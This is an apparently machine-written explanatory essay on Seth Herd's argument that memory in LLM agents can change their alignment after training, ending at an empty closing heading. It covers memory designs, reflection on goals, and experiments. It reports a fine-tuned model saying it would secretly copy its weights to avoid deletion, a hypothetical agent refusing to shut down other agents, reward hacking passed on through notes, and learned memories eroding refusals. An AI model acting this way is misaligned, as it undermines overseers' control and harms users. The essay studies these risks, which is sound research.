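# Seth Herd's Argument That Memory in LLM Agents Changes the Alignment Problem

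## What did Herd argue, and why expect AI agents to have memory?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Much of this work is training done before a system is released. Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argued that AI agents will soon remember what they learn while working, and that some of it will change how they act on their values, or which values they settle on. Herd published the post in April 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. "AGI" in the title stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can.

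These agents run on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that produce text piece by piece. An LLM's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text, then use alignment training, often reinforcement learning from human feedback, to adjust the weights further so that the model behaves as they want. All this happens before release, and telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change its weights, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. A model can still learn a new task from examples in its context window, the text it can take in at once. But that knowledge disappears before the next conversation, according to MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*.

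An LLM agent is a model that software runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out tasks with many steps. Agents usually start each task afresh too. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes a standard design in which the agent takes a task, calls its tools, returns a result and resets. This makes safety easier to reason about, because nothing left over from one task can affect the next.

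Herd uses "memory" for anything an agent learns in use that lasts beyond a single session, whether as text or as changed weights. The argument has five steps, though Herd did not number them:

1. Agents will get memory, because an agent that learns on the job is worth much more than one that can't.
2. Memory will hold beliefs and habits. Some will be dull ("reports go in this folder") and some won't ("LLM agents are a type of person").
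3. Some of these beliefs and habits will change how an agent applies its values.
4. Developers will find it hard to block that kind of learning without also blocking the useful kind.
5. So an agent's alignment can change after its training has ended.

A commenter, plex, took this to mean that most current alignment work will fail on future systems. Herd disagreed, saying that training the LLM well still matters because a learning agent is still built around one, but that this training probably leaves a gap. Herd also left open whether shifting values would get better or worse. Most of the post explains why memory is useful, which memory systems exist and why agents weren't yet using them. It discusses values more briefly, and Herd returned to them at length in September 2025.

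The emphasis on memory fits Herd's background. Herd received a PhD in 2006 and worked in computational cognitive neuroscience until the end of 2022, building neural-network models of vision, decision-making and memory for events. Herd is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute. Herd compares current LLMs to people who have no memory of their own experiences and very little ability to plan.

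### Why memory pays

Herd expects agents to have memory mostly for economic reasons. He compares agents without it to people with dense anterograde amnesia, who keep what they already know but can't learn anything new. (Samuel Knoche, in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, uses the same comparison for models that lose everything when a conversation ends.) Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions, but almost every job has quirks. Even in data entry, an ordinary worker learns to recognise the common errors, and a supervisor can point out once that two fields tend to get swapped. For someone with amnesia, every quirk has to go into the instructions. Herd wrote that people were building agents this way in 2025, and reportedly found it as maddening as supervising such a worker would be.

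Memory also saves an agent from having to solve the same problem twice. Models can work out difficult problems if they run for longer, but that costs money. An agent that can't store its solution has to repeat the work at the same expense, and it might not find the solution again.

Long tasks are a less certain reason to expect agents to have memory. People manage a big project by remembering which parts they have finished and which depend on others. Agents in 2025 mostly worked from start to finish with little planning, relying on the context window alone. Yet METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had found that the length of task they could complete was growing exponentially. This counts slightly against Herd's argument, since the agents were improving without lasting memory. Herd replied that METR's tasks might not need much memory, but offered this only as a possibility. The claim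 that *some* long tasks would go better with memory doesn't depend on that guess.

One commenter, Noosphere89, went further and called the lack of memory probably the only thing keeping LLMs from being "drop-in remote workers". Noosphere89 drew on gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, who had traced nearly all the baffling weaknesses of LLMs to their frozen weights. Given more time, a person who fumbles one step of a long job tends to improve and get it right after a few tries, while a model that can't learn mostly gets more attempts with the same chance of success. Noosphere89 thought that learning from the context window helped, but far too little. Herd welcomed the argument but pointed to another weakness, which was that models had only partly learned to manage a long train of thought.

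Users also want memory. Raphael Roche, another commenter, thought ChatGPT seemed more intelligent and more human as its memory file filled up, and missed the feature after switching to other assistants. Businesses want models that improve from feedback, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*.

### Three kinds of memory

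Herd thought that no breakthrough was necessary, because developers already had three kinds of memory they could adapt.

| Kind | What it stores | How the agent recalls it | Where it fails | Nearest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed context | A running summary of the task, inside the context window | The model reads it at each step | Good summaries are hard to script, and space is limited | Working memory |
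| Retrieval of stored text | Records of what the agent took in and produced, in an outside database | A search finds relevant records and puts them into the context window | The search misses the relevant record, or slows down as the database grows | Memory for particular experiences |
| Fine-tuning | New facts and skills, in the weights | There is no look-up: the changed weights affect every answer | Each round of training takes time and money, and can damage older abilities | General knowledge and practised skill |

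Retrieval, usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), began as a way to fetch documents that people had written. Herd was interested in agents that would store and fetch their own experiences. Herd worried least about managed context, considering it the kind of memory least likely to let beliefs evolve over a long period.

Catastrophic forgetting is the damage that fine-tuning does to a model's older abilities. Herd cited a single paper to say that a newer technique had "all but eliminated" it, which was probably too optimistic. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen (2026) writes that large models already trained on a lot of text forget much less than the small networks of earlier research, but that the problem has not gone away entirely.

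OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT's memory while the discussion was under way, and gwern wondered whether the company had begun some light fine-tuning for each user. Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali thought this almost certainly wrong, because a personal version of the model, or even a small personal add-on to it, must stay on the machine that trained it, whereas OpenAI saves money by sending each request to any idle machine. About a month later gwern agreed, on different evidence. Users found that ChatGPT either remembered something from an earlier session or didn't, and that it drew on only a few sessions at a time. Retrieval would produce that pattern, whereas fine-tuning would produce fuzzy recall with traces of every recent session. So gwern concluded that ChatGPT was using ordinary retrieval plus a written summary of the user, and hadn't noticed any large benefit from it. Ali's point gives any company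 with millions of users a reason to try storing memories as text before fine-tuning a model for each user.

### Agent memory by late 2026

In April 2025 Herd knew of no agent with the kind of long-term memory that the argument is about. The components existed, but developers decided what their agents would learn. Herd attributed this to the agents' general incompetence. They could do little without careful design or training for the specific task, and they were also bad at directing their own memory. ChatGPT was a partial exception because it could save notes about a user without a direct request, but it did so as a chatbot, not as an agent working through a job.

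Developers now sell the kind of memory features that Herd couldn't find. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude models create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* announced a public beta of a similar feature for agents. One customer quoted there, who uses agents to verify documents, reports that they remember common issues, "including ones we didn't think about", and that verification is 30% faster. A testimonial on a product page is weak evidence for the speedup, but it is better evidence that agents now decide some of what goes into memory.

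Agents have also begun to share memory. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a feature called "dreaming", available to developers on request, that reorganises memory between sessions and collects lessons from several agents, such as recurring mistakes and ways of working that they converge on. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), which Herd wrote with collaborators, describes a simpler case, in which several copies of Anthropic's coding agent working on the same task can share one file of notes.

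These products keep memory in forms that developers can inspect. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a developer can make a memory store read-only. If an agent can write to the store, each change creates a new version linked to the session it came from, and people can correct bad entries. Ding and colleagues found more research on how agents accumulate and retrieve memories than on how to govern those memories or undo mistakes.

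### Are text notes enough?

By 2026 the subject was usually called continual learning, meaning lasting updates to an agent while it is deployed, whether in its weights, notes, tools or surrounding software. For *Perspectives on continual learning* (2026), Herd and collaborators asked a small group of safety researchers about a working definition. An agent counted as an *effective* continual learner to the extent that it makes lasting updates during deployment, learns new abilities efficiently from them, and doesn't forget the old ones. Two of the researchers objected that this seemed to require changes to the weights and to exclude a model that writes skills down for itself, and people disagree about whether such a model should count.

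The same post quotes several writers who think storing lessons as text will be enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, predicted in February 2026 that skills and context would mostly solve continual learning, and that this would be clear within the year. He reasoned that because a better model arrives every few months, anyone who trains their own lessons into a model's weights must repeat the training or stay a model behind. Dean Ball, another commentator on AI, reported a change of mind after working with new coding agents. Given a complex project, Claude Opus 4.6 would look for similar earlier projects, notice that one had run into trouble over a non-obvious step in preparing the data, and plan around it. Ball could not see how this differed from on-the-job learning.

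Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI, thinks such examples miss most of what learning is. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he separates keeping track of information from building new knowledge. Suppose an LLM were trained on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then given a linear algebra textbook in its context window. Byrnes predicts that it couldn't solve problems the book doesn't cover. The model produces each piece of text in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on those before it. To understand eigenvectors it must first understand matrix multiplication, and before that matrices, and there aren't enough layers to learn all of this in one pass. The weights don't change between passes, so the model understands the book no better on the next one. A student would struggle too, but after some weeks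 her brain would have changed and the book would start to make sense.

A commenter replied that the model can write notes to itself, putting what its last layers work out into words that its first layers can read on the next pass. Further training might teach a model to write explanations that it can absorb especially easily. Byrnes answered that such notes are only more textbook. The commenter still thought the idea plausible, though slightly less so than before, and added that automating AI research might not require learning at that depth, since models already learn the field's main concepts in training.

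Byrnes acknowledged that nobody had run the experiment. Byrnes also pointed to a view among mathematicians that LLMs had not come up with useful new conceptual frames, but such evidence goes out of date quickly. In May 2026 Lampinen noted that language models had recently reached new insights in areas where a human mathematician might still learn more efficiently. Lampinen thinks it might be enough for a model to write notes, retrieve them when needed and later train on them, but doesn't rule out that something more fundamental has to change.

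The two camps are largely discussing different tasks. Ball's agent remembered a problem in a dataset, while Byrnes asks whether an isolated population of AIs could found new sciences over a century. Herd's argument requires only the simpler ability, because a belief like "LLM agents are a type of person" fits on one line of a notes file and uses concepts that every LLM already has. If Byrnes is right, agents will need weight updates for the most ambitious work, but a line of text can still change how they behave in the meantime.

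The dispute does affect how easily people could notice such a change and reverse it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes bounded, legible updates from unbounded, inscrutable ones, and treats these differences as matters of degree. Bounded updates can move an agent only so far from the version its developers tested, and legible updates let people read what it has learned. Text does well on both counts because people can open the file and can restore the tested model by deleting it. Weight updates are harder to read and can move an agent arbitrarily far from the tested version unless developers limit them. They also change the same weights that alignment training adjusted, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that no firewall separates the weights that make a model safe from those that make it capable.

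Developers will probably use both text and weights to store memories. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* (2026), from the same series as the survey, expects text to be more efficient for some memories and weights for others. Text may not stay readable, however. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training models to write and use their own notes, with a penalty for length so that the notes still fit in the context window, but acknowledges that the penalty might push models towards dense notes that people find hard to read. One of the researchers in *Perspectives on continual learning* worried that agents might write so much that people could hardly review it, and that even a blatant signal from one agent to another could go unnoticed.

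## How could learning change what an agent values?

Learning could change an agent's values in two ways. A new belief about the world could change how it applies a value it already has. Or the agent could think about the values themselves, reach a conclusion and remember it.

### New beliefs

People act on their values based on what they believe about the world, so a change in their beliefs can change what they do. Most learning isn't worrying because it only makes someone better at what they were already trying to do. Herd gave two childhood examples of learning that does more than that. One child finds out that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. Another discovers that lying works and begins to pursue the same rewards quite differently.

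Herd's example for AI is an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest to people, a common aim of alignment training. At some point the agent reasons that "people" includes some AIs, and stores this conclusion in memory. Herd wrote only that it would then apply its values "very differently". For example, suppose that a month later an administrator asks the agent to shut down some older agents and wipe their files, and a search of its memory brings up the note about people. The agent would once have done the job without hesitation, but now it treats it as harming someone. It might refuse, or warn the older agents because it is supposed to be honest with people, even though nobody has retrained it or changed its instructions. An agent without memory could have reached the same conclusion, but would have lost it at the end of the session.

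Herd's claim is about functional alignment, meaning how well an agent's actual conduct fits what its developers intended. It therefore applies even if this agent's values haven't changed, because the administrator still can't get the old agents shut down. One could argue that the agent still wants to avoid harming people and has only changed its mind about who counts as a person. Herd (2023) observed in *The alignment stability problem* that most people who gain or lose a religion still want to help others and change only their beliefs about how to do it, which supports this view.

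Besides, a belief about whether an AI is a person is partly a value judgment, while a belief about where meat comes from is purely factual. Two people could agree on everything about how an AI works and still disagree about whether it is a person, because calling something a person partly means saying it deserves a certain kind of treatment. Richard Ngo, who writes on AI alignment, makes a related point in *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023). He expects an AI's values to be entangled with the concepts it uses to understand the world, as human values are. For example, it would be bizarre to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods.

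The distinction between beliefs and values matters more when developers try to fix the problem. They can correct a mistaken belief by deleting the note or explaining that by "people" they mean human beings, and the agent's own values may give it a reason to welcome the correction. Stronger training in harmlessness could backfire, however, because an agent that still counts AIs as people would then protect them more firmly. If the agent's value has changed, better information won't change it back, and the agent may try to keep its new value. Developers would then have to retrain the model or restore an earlier version.

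A new belief could also lead an agent to question whether it should obey. StanislavKrym, a commenter on the April post, imagined an AI that follows all orders except those its developer's rules forbid, and then realises that its widespread use is bad for humanity. It might stop cooperating, or keep obeying until it was powerful enough not to need humans. Herd replied that these were two of many possible outcomes for an agent that could reason and remember its conclusions, and that it was very hard to predict which would occur.

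### Reflection on goals

Herd calls it "value crystallization" when an agent's loose or conflicting values settle into a coherent set because the agent reflects on them and remembers the result. If this goes far enough, the agent reaches reflective stability, where it keeps the goals it has examined and guards them against change. This stability would be excellent if the goals were good, and very bad otherwise.

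Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, describe the same thing as the problem of designing alignment mechanisms that an AI wouldn't disable if it could. In an earlier post of the same name, James Lucassen says that most alignment work doesn't attempt this. When researchers say that training has made a model more aligned, they mean that it is friendly more often and harder to trick into misbehaving, and they aren't predicting what it would value after long reflection. Lucassen thinks this is probably the right approach, since alignment that survives reflection seems much harder, but it means there are thoughts the AI must not have.

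An agent with a single clear goal would probably protect that goal without outside help. If it wants diamonds, it will try to avoid becoming an agent that doesn't, because then there would be fewer diamonds. But an agent with many goals must decide which ones to protect, and Herd suggested in 2023 that reflection might reduce them to one. Two years later, Herd still couldn't find useful work on which goals such an agent would end up with. The alignment researcher Alex Turner had come closest, but concluded only that at least the strongest goal should survive.

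Herd's *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) explores the question through an imaginary Anthropic agent nicknamed SuperClaude. SuperClaude reasons about as well as a smart, focused human and has somewhat better long-term memory than agents had in 2025. Herd also assumes that it is genuinely nice and that training left no hidden goal in its weights.

A user asks SuperClaude to evaluate a product, and it starts by sorting the reviews into real and fake, and into useful and useless. When it finishes, it recalls why it was sorting them: it was trying to find out how good the product is, because the user asked. Normally it will stop there and hand over its results. But it could go on to consider why it does what users ask, and it may not have a good answer.

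Developers train agents to ask what their subgoals are for, since an agent that doesn't ask can waste hours on a useless one. Herd finds it hard to believe that an agent would always stop asking when it reaches the user's request, because only some sort of label distinguishes that request from the subgoals below it.

Lucassen had made much the same argument about an ability he calls "stepping back". For example, someone fumbling for a light switch in the dark gives up and feels along the wall methodically, and when that fails, fetches a phone. To complete a long task, an agent must judge well when to step back, because it would be stuck with its first idea if it never did so and would make no progress if it did so constantly. Since agents practise this in every kind of work, Lucassen expects the ability to generalise widely, perhaps to the point where an agent steps back from the goal of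 doing what humans say.

Lucassen was quite unsure of this. The argument fails if any of its four steps is wrong, and people have a poor record of predicting which humanlike habits an AI will need. Humans are also a counterexample, because they are good at giving up on a light switch that doesn't work but bad at reconsidering their larger priorities. Many pursue a project for years without asking whether they still want it. If AIs are similar, an agent could do very useful work and seldom question its instructions.

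Herd argues that an LLM agent has a reason to question even its top goal, because it helps to know what a goal is before pursuing it. An LLM's goals are unusually unclear. They are implicit in its weights, and neither the model nor its developers can simply look them up. The standard argument that an agent wouldn't question its top goal is that an agent that changes its goal won't achieve the original one. For example, an agent told to fetch coffee won't fetch it if it decides to do something else. Herd accepts this argument where a change of goal is the only possible result of the questioning.

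SuperClaude might reach any of these conclusions, all of which come from Herd's lists:

- It wants to be helpful, harmless and honest in the way that its creators intended.
- "Helpfulness" means acting on suggestions that appear earlier in its context window, and these don't have to come from a human.
- Harmlessness matters most, and it requires forcing humans to be safe.
- It has many small goals for different situations, which it should combine into one.
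- Its current goal is the one that counts, because it can't fully achieve that goal if it later switches to another. (In Herd's example, the goal is a research report.)

Some of these are strange because reflection can take an agent far from anything in its training. Developers train and test a model on situations they can think of, mostly ordinary ones. But a model can reason its way into an untested situation, for example by working out how its goals would apply if it ran the world. Its training may have taught it something that looks like harmlessness in every ordinary case but differs from it in this one.

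Herd's case for expecting a bad conclusion is what he calls a weak form of the counting argument. The strong form is based on a count of every goal an AI could have, hardly any of which are good for humans. Herd agrees with two critics of that argument, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, that this count is irrelevant because training doesn't pick goals at random. The weak form covers only the plausible goals that would explain how current LLMs behave, and the question is whether the intended one is more likely than all the others combined. Herd doesn't like how this count is coming out, though he admits it is extremely inexact.

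The weak form gives a reason to doubt that training has produced exactly the intended goal, but it is less informative about how much harm the difference would do. Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, sent Herd a list of alternative goals. One was to act so that whoever wrote an instruction *would believe* that the AI had followed it. For an ordinary task, this is mostly the same as following the instruction. The difference would matter a great deal if the AI could easily fool the person. The danger therefore depends on how capable the agent is and what it is doing, as well as on the number of rival goals.

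Whatever SuperClaude concludes might then become hard to change, which Herd compares to a liquid turning solid. An agent that wants to make paperclips and also collect stamps can't put maximum effort into both. Once it notices that its goals compete, it has a reason to rank them and to make sure that its future self keeps to the ranking. It can do that only if it has memory. Herd used to hope that this would work in humans' favour, with an AI locking in the goals its developers gave it while it was still less capable than a human. He now thinks this is unlikely to happen by default, because a sensible agent would first check which goals matter most, and that would involve the same reflection he is worried about.

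### What might set reflection off

One way an agent's values could change is through what Ngo calls "value systematization", in which the agent comes to see its old values as special cases of something simpler and broader. His main example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions and gives clear answers where they conflict. But utilitarianism sometimes requires things that most people find appalling. Ngo describes this as a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, by which he means keeping one's existing values.

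An AI could systematize its values in good or bad directions. One that valued both obedience and human morality might come to value doing what humans would have wanted in some idealized setting, while one that valued emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might come to value influence over people. Ngo also gives reasons to expect AIs to systematize their values less than humans do. Brains are small and learn from little data, so they need simple rules more than large neural networks do. Even humans mostly systematize only their morals, and rarely feel the need to do the same with other preferences, such as their taste in food.

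Ngo says systematization could happen during training, in which case it wouldn't depend on memory. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026), a series of posts by Subramani, Arike and five others, including Herd, applies the idea to agents that keep learning after release. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, lists four things that could lead such an agent to reflect on its highest goals.

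The most obvious way learning could change an agent's values is through conflict between its goals. An agent sometimes can't be helpful, harmless and honest all at once, and if it keeps facing this conflict, it might resolve it by ranking one goal above the others. Lucassen imagined giving GPT-4 a thousand such dilemmas and forcing it to find a stable set of values. He expected the outcome to surprise people, because it would depend on the relative strength of whatever inhuman rules of thumb the model uses to recognise each value.

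Developers may also trigger reflection by asking for it. In Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to think and behave, the company says it hopes Claude will reflect carefully on its core values and find that it endorses them. Anthropic seems to think that values hold up better after such reflection. If they do, keeping models from reflecting at all would lose that benefit.

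Agents will also face situations in which human preferences are poorly defined. To do what people want in those situations, they must work out what people *would* want, which requires thinking about values.

The last trigger is a change in the agent's basic beliefs about what exists. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that being the same person over time consists only of psychological continuity. He reasoned that no sharp line therefore separates one's future self from other people, so it makes no sense to care greatly about one's future self and not at all about other people. An LLM that valued the welfare of conscious beings might similarly become convinced that consciousness doesn't exist. It might keep caring about what people ordinarily call consciousness, find something else to care about, or decide that nothing matters. Here a new belief starts the reflection, so the two ways of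 changing an agent's values can't always be separated.

### Why once might be enough

Herd suggests that training could make an agent reflect on its top-level goals only rarely, but that this might not be enough, because a single instance could do lasting damage if the agent has even a little memory.

A made-up calculation, which isn't Herd's, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that an agent reaches some troubling conclusion with probability *p* in any one session, and that it always stores the conclusion and nobody ever erases it. The chance that the conclusion is in memory after *n* sessions is

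1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.001, this comes to 63% after 1,000 sessions. A model without memory would reach the conclusion just as often, but the conclusion would affect only about one session in 1,000. If an agent with memory acts on the conclusion in every session from then on, it affects an average of about 368 of the first 1,000 sessions.

The calculation assumes that sessions are independent and that all of them share one memory store. If each user's agent had a separate store and ran for only ten sessions, the chance for any one store would be about 1%. Real sessions also aren't independent, since what an agent remembers will make some conclusions more likely and others less likely. People might find the entry and delete it, or the agent's search might fail to retrieve it. The formula also applies equally to good conclusions, so memory could preserve a resolution to be more careful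 as well as one to seize power.

### Could reflection go well?

An agent's existing values will influence what it learns. People tend to interpret new experiences in light of what they already care about, which often makes them care about it more. They also sometimes notice that a subgoal has led them away from what they really wanted. An agent that checked its work against its present values might correct itself in the same way. But work can also change people for the worse. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives the examples of people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time, and salespeople who get better at manipulating others.

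A well-disposed model might even improve its values by reflecting on them, as many people have done in extending their concern to animals. Herd hopes for something like this, and thinks Claude's understanding of ethics and apparent commitment to it might be a foundation for lasting alignment. In one long conversation, Herd pressed Claude Opus 4.1 to examine its goals, and the model came up with the idea of stopping its future self from reinterpreting them. Herd prompted it heavily, so this is weak evidence about what an agent would do unprompted during a job.

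Still, Herd thinks it is too optimistic to count on a nice model choosing nice goals. A kind ten-year-old seldom grows into a sadist, but children have brain mechanisms that keep empathy and social approval rewarding however much they learn and reason. LLMs lack these mechanisms, and Herd regards their values as closer to habits. A model could therefore understand kindness and still decide that kindness wasn't its real goal. He suggests a better comparison might be hoping that a brilliant, highly neurodivergent child raised in a cult will have the same values at twenty as at four.

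This shows that LLMs lack what keeps human values stable, but their training might do the same job. One commenter on the September post pointed out that people can ask why they get thirsty, and whether they want to, but can't stop getting thirsty. Developers have used an enormous amount of computing power to make LLMs follow instructions, and the commenter found it very hard to imagine a model reasoning its way out of that training. The commenter accepted that a model might learn the wrong version of the goal or find a creative way to misinterpret it. Much of Herd's worry therefore remains, because a SuperClaude could still have the goal of being helpful and decide that it can achieve it without any humans.

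In a small survey that Herd and collaborators published in 2026, eight of nine safety researchers expected LLM agents that learn continually to reflect on their goals. But only three of seven expected reflection to cause significant drift in the goals of early transformative agents, defined as those able to do the work of most full-time jobs or work that earns over half of the world's wages. One respondent thought reflection was most likely when an agent's tendencies conflict or its goals don't settle what to do in a new situation, and less likely when it already has a single overriding goal.

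## What have experiments found so far?

When Herd published the argument in April 2025, the evidence for it was a few anecdotes. The best known was "Nova", a type of chat in which ChatGPT told a user that it was self-aware and wanted to survive. Users triggered these chats by accident, mostly with GPT-4o. In March 2025, a LessWrong moderator reported 10 to 20 submissions a day inspired by such chats. Some people speculated that ChatGPT's memory feature may have caused them.

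Other stories involved no lasting memory. People who left models talking to each other at length reported extreme statements of values, including a group of chatbots plotting a revolution. Herd's *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* quotes a milder case from Anthropic's report on Claude 4. Even in automated tests where the models had specific tasks, they drifted into "spiritual bliss" within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions.

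Herd hadn't read deeply into the April stories or tried to reproduce them, and he later agreed that role-playing explains much of what happens in such chats. He wanted experiments instead, such as giving an agent a simple retrieval or fine-tuning memory, putting it in a text-based world where it didn't need to be competent, and seeing what beliefs it formed. In September he still couldn't find a study of what happens when models reason about their own goals. His session with Claude Opus 4.1 was a rough version of one, which he ran only once to avoid picking the best of several. For a proper experiment, he suggested that a second model could ask the leading questions and that researchers should measure behaviour as well as stated beliefs.

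### Do beliefs shift as an agent works?

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views, gave them something to do, and then asked again. They also set small tasks in which the model's choice of tool implied a view, as booking a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. In between, the model debated another model, faced one that was trying to persuade it, read long texts or did its own research online. Two of the models, both from 2025, changed as follows:

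| Activity | GPT-5, stated beliefs | GPT-5, tool choices | Claude Sonnet 4, stated beliefs | Claude Sonnet 4, tool choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

Debate changed the models' positions much more than reading or research did, but some of the gap between 54.7% and 1.7% may come from the difference in topics. The debates were about moral dilemmas and about unsafe requests that one model would accept and the other would refuse, while the reading and research were about politics.

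Some of the models that changed their minds became more cautious, because Claude often refused the unsafe requests and persuaded its partner that they might be harmful.

An agent's tool choices didn't always follow its stated beliefs. After a debate, Claude changed 40.0% of its tool choices but only 24.9% of its stated beliefs. When one model tried to persuade another, stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while tool choices kept changing as the conversation went on. Checking only an agent's stated beliefs could therefore miss changes in its behavior.

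Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most relevant to each political question, and the models' shifts after reading didn't consistently get smaller. Showing the models only those sentences didn't reliably reproduce the shifts either. The models seem to have picked up a text's general outlook more than any particular fact in it, which doesn't look much like Herd's example of a child who learns where meat comes from. This check covered only two models and six texts.

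All these measurements were taken right after the activity, while the text was still in the context window. The experiment therefore shows that an agent's views can change during a session, but not whether the change would last.

### Teaching a model that AIs are people

In 2026 a researcher tested a case very close to Herd's example of an agent that decides "people" includes some AIs. The researcher invented a report, dated 2027, in which a prestigious consortium concludes that the most advanced LLMs are moral persons. The researcher then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a fairly small 2025 model, on 6,903 documents that treated the report as real. Afterward, most of the researcher's measures indicated a fairly firm belief in the report.

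An auditor model then tested the fine-tuned model and the original in seven scenarios, usually five times each. The largest difference appeared in an interview about AI welfare. The fine-tuned model called itself a moral person, although the imaginary report covered only 11 frontier models, not including Qwen. In one run, the fine-tuned model said it would secretly copy its weights to another server to avoid deletion. But it said it would not disable a shutdown, which it described as an attack on the operator's control.

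In five workplace scenarios it behaved much like the original model. In one of them, the auditor asked it to delete a long-running AI system that had said it wanted to continue existing. This is almost the same request as the administrator's in the earlier example, and the new belief made little difference. (The seventh scenario was uninformative because the fine-tuned model kept inventing the results of its actions.)

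This experiment is the closest test of Herd's example because the researcher planted the same kind of belief and then watched how the model acted, including in situations that didn't mention the belief. The result partly supports Herd. The belief strongly affected what the model said it would do in conversations about AI welfare, but had hardly any effect when the model was working. One explanation is that the model knew the supposed fact but needed a cue, such as the year 2027, to recall it.

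An agent that keeps its beliefs in a notes file might not need the cue. The researcher also asked 50 short questions about an AI that had stolen money from its user. The original model almost never sided with the AI, while the fine-tuned one did so in 38% of its answers. When the original model had a summary of the report in its prompt, it sided with the AI even more often than the fine-tuned one. The researcher ran out of time and money before testing this prompted version on the seven scenarios, so there is the least evidence about the version most like Herd's agent. Because the researcher chose the belief, the experiment can't show how likely an agent is to arrive at it on its own.

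### What agents carry over from past work

Most of what a working agent stores will be about how to do its job. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) reported in *Your Agent May Misevolve* that even this can weaken its safety training. They had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large model, work through ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down strategies based on its attempts. When they then asked it for harmful code, it refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them, although its weights hadn't changed. Successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so fewer than half of the lost refusals led to a successful attack.

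This is good evidence for Herd's claim that useful and harmful learning are difficult to separate, since the agent had been learning to fix bugs. But the comparison was with an agent that had no strategies, so it can't show how much of the effect came from these particular lessons and how much from being given any long coding advice. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories only as a reference, its refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, which suggests that it had been following those memories too readily.

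In a separate test, the researchers wrote 40 sets of memories by hand. Each set contained past actions in sales, customer service, medicine or finance and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, repeated the actions that had been rewarded, against the interests of the user or the business. None of the models did this without the memories. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The test doesn't measure how often models would learn such bad lessons on their own.

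In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent built on the older Qwen2.5-72B was about equally safe until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs show that it had recently refunded an unreasonable request, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. This is what Herd meant by saying that once might be enough. The evidence is thin because the researchers checked the agent with only ten test requests at a time. By contrast, Shao and colleagues found that models that trained their own weights on tasks they had invented became less safe gradually, over 200 training steps.

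Memories unrelated to a task can still affect how an agent does it. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a few facts about a user's private life and then a professional task. For example, when a user who skims novels asks for a large product catalogue to be merged, the agent sets the validation to "quick" instead of "comprehensive". The researchers measured the share of critical settings that switched to a worse value than the model had chosen without any memories. With memories of an impatient, frugal or similarly inclined user, the models averaged between 38% and 83%. With equally long but neutral memories, they averaged between 5% and 12%, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the difference.

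The researchers deliberately tested worst cases. They used an automated process to rewrite each scenario up to four times and kept the version that distorted the settings most. Some memories also shared words with the available settings. When the researchers used memories without this overlap, the excess over neutral memories fell from 43 to 18 percentage points for GPT-5.4, but only from 74 to 63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models date from 2026, so the problem isn't confined to old ones.

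The preferences spread too widely, whereas Qwen's belief about AI personhood hardly spread at all. One likely reason is that the preferences were in the context window, where they were always available to the model. Memory software can make this worse. Dabas and colleagues found that it often left out the personal context when it saved a preference, so a remark about someone's private life became a general instruction.

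Bad habits carried over less easily in an experiment reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Agents built on the 2026 model GPT-5.6 Luna had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Of the agents that first saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen a cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect was therefore lost between sessions, where Herd's argument requires it to persist.

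The results also depend on the model. When Vaid showed accepted cheats to Claude Opus 5.5, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated.

In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found that when an agent deliberately saved a goal in its notes, a later session sometimes acted on it. However, the researchers had used prompts to give the first agent that goal.

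### Agents that write their own values

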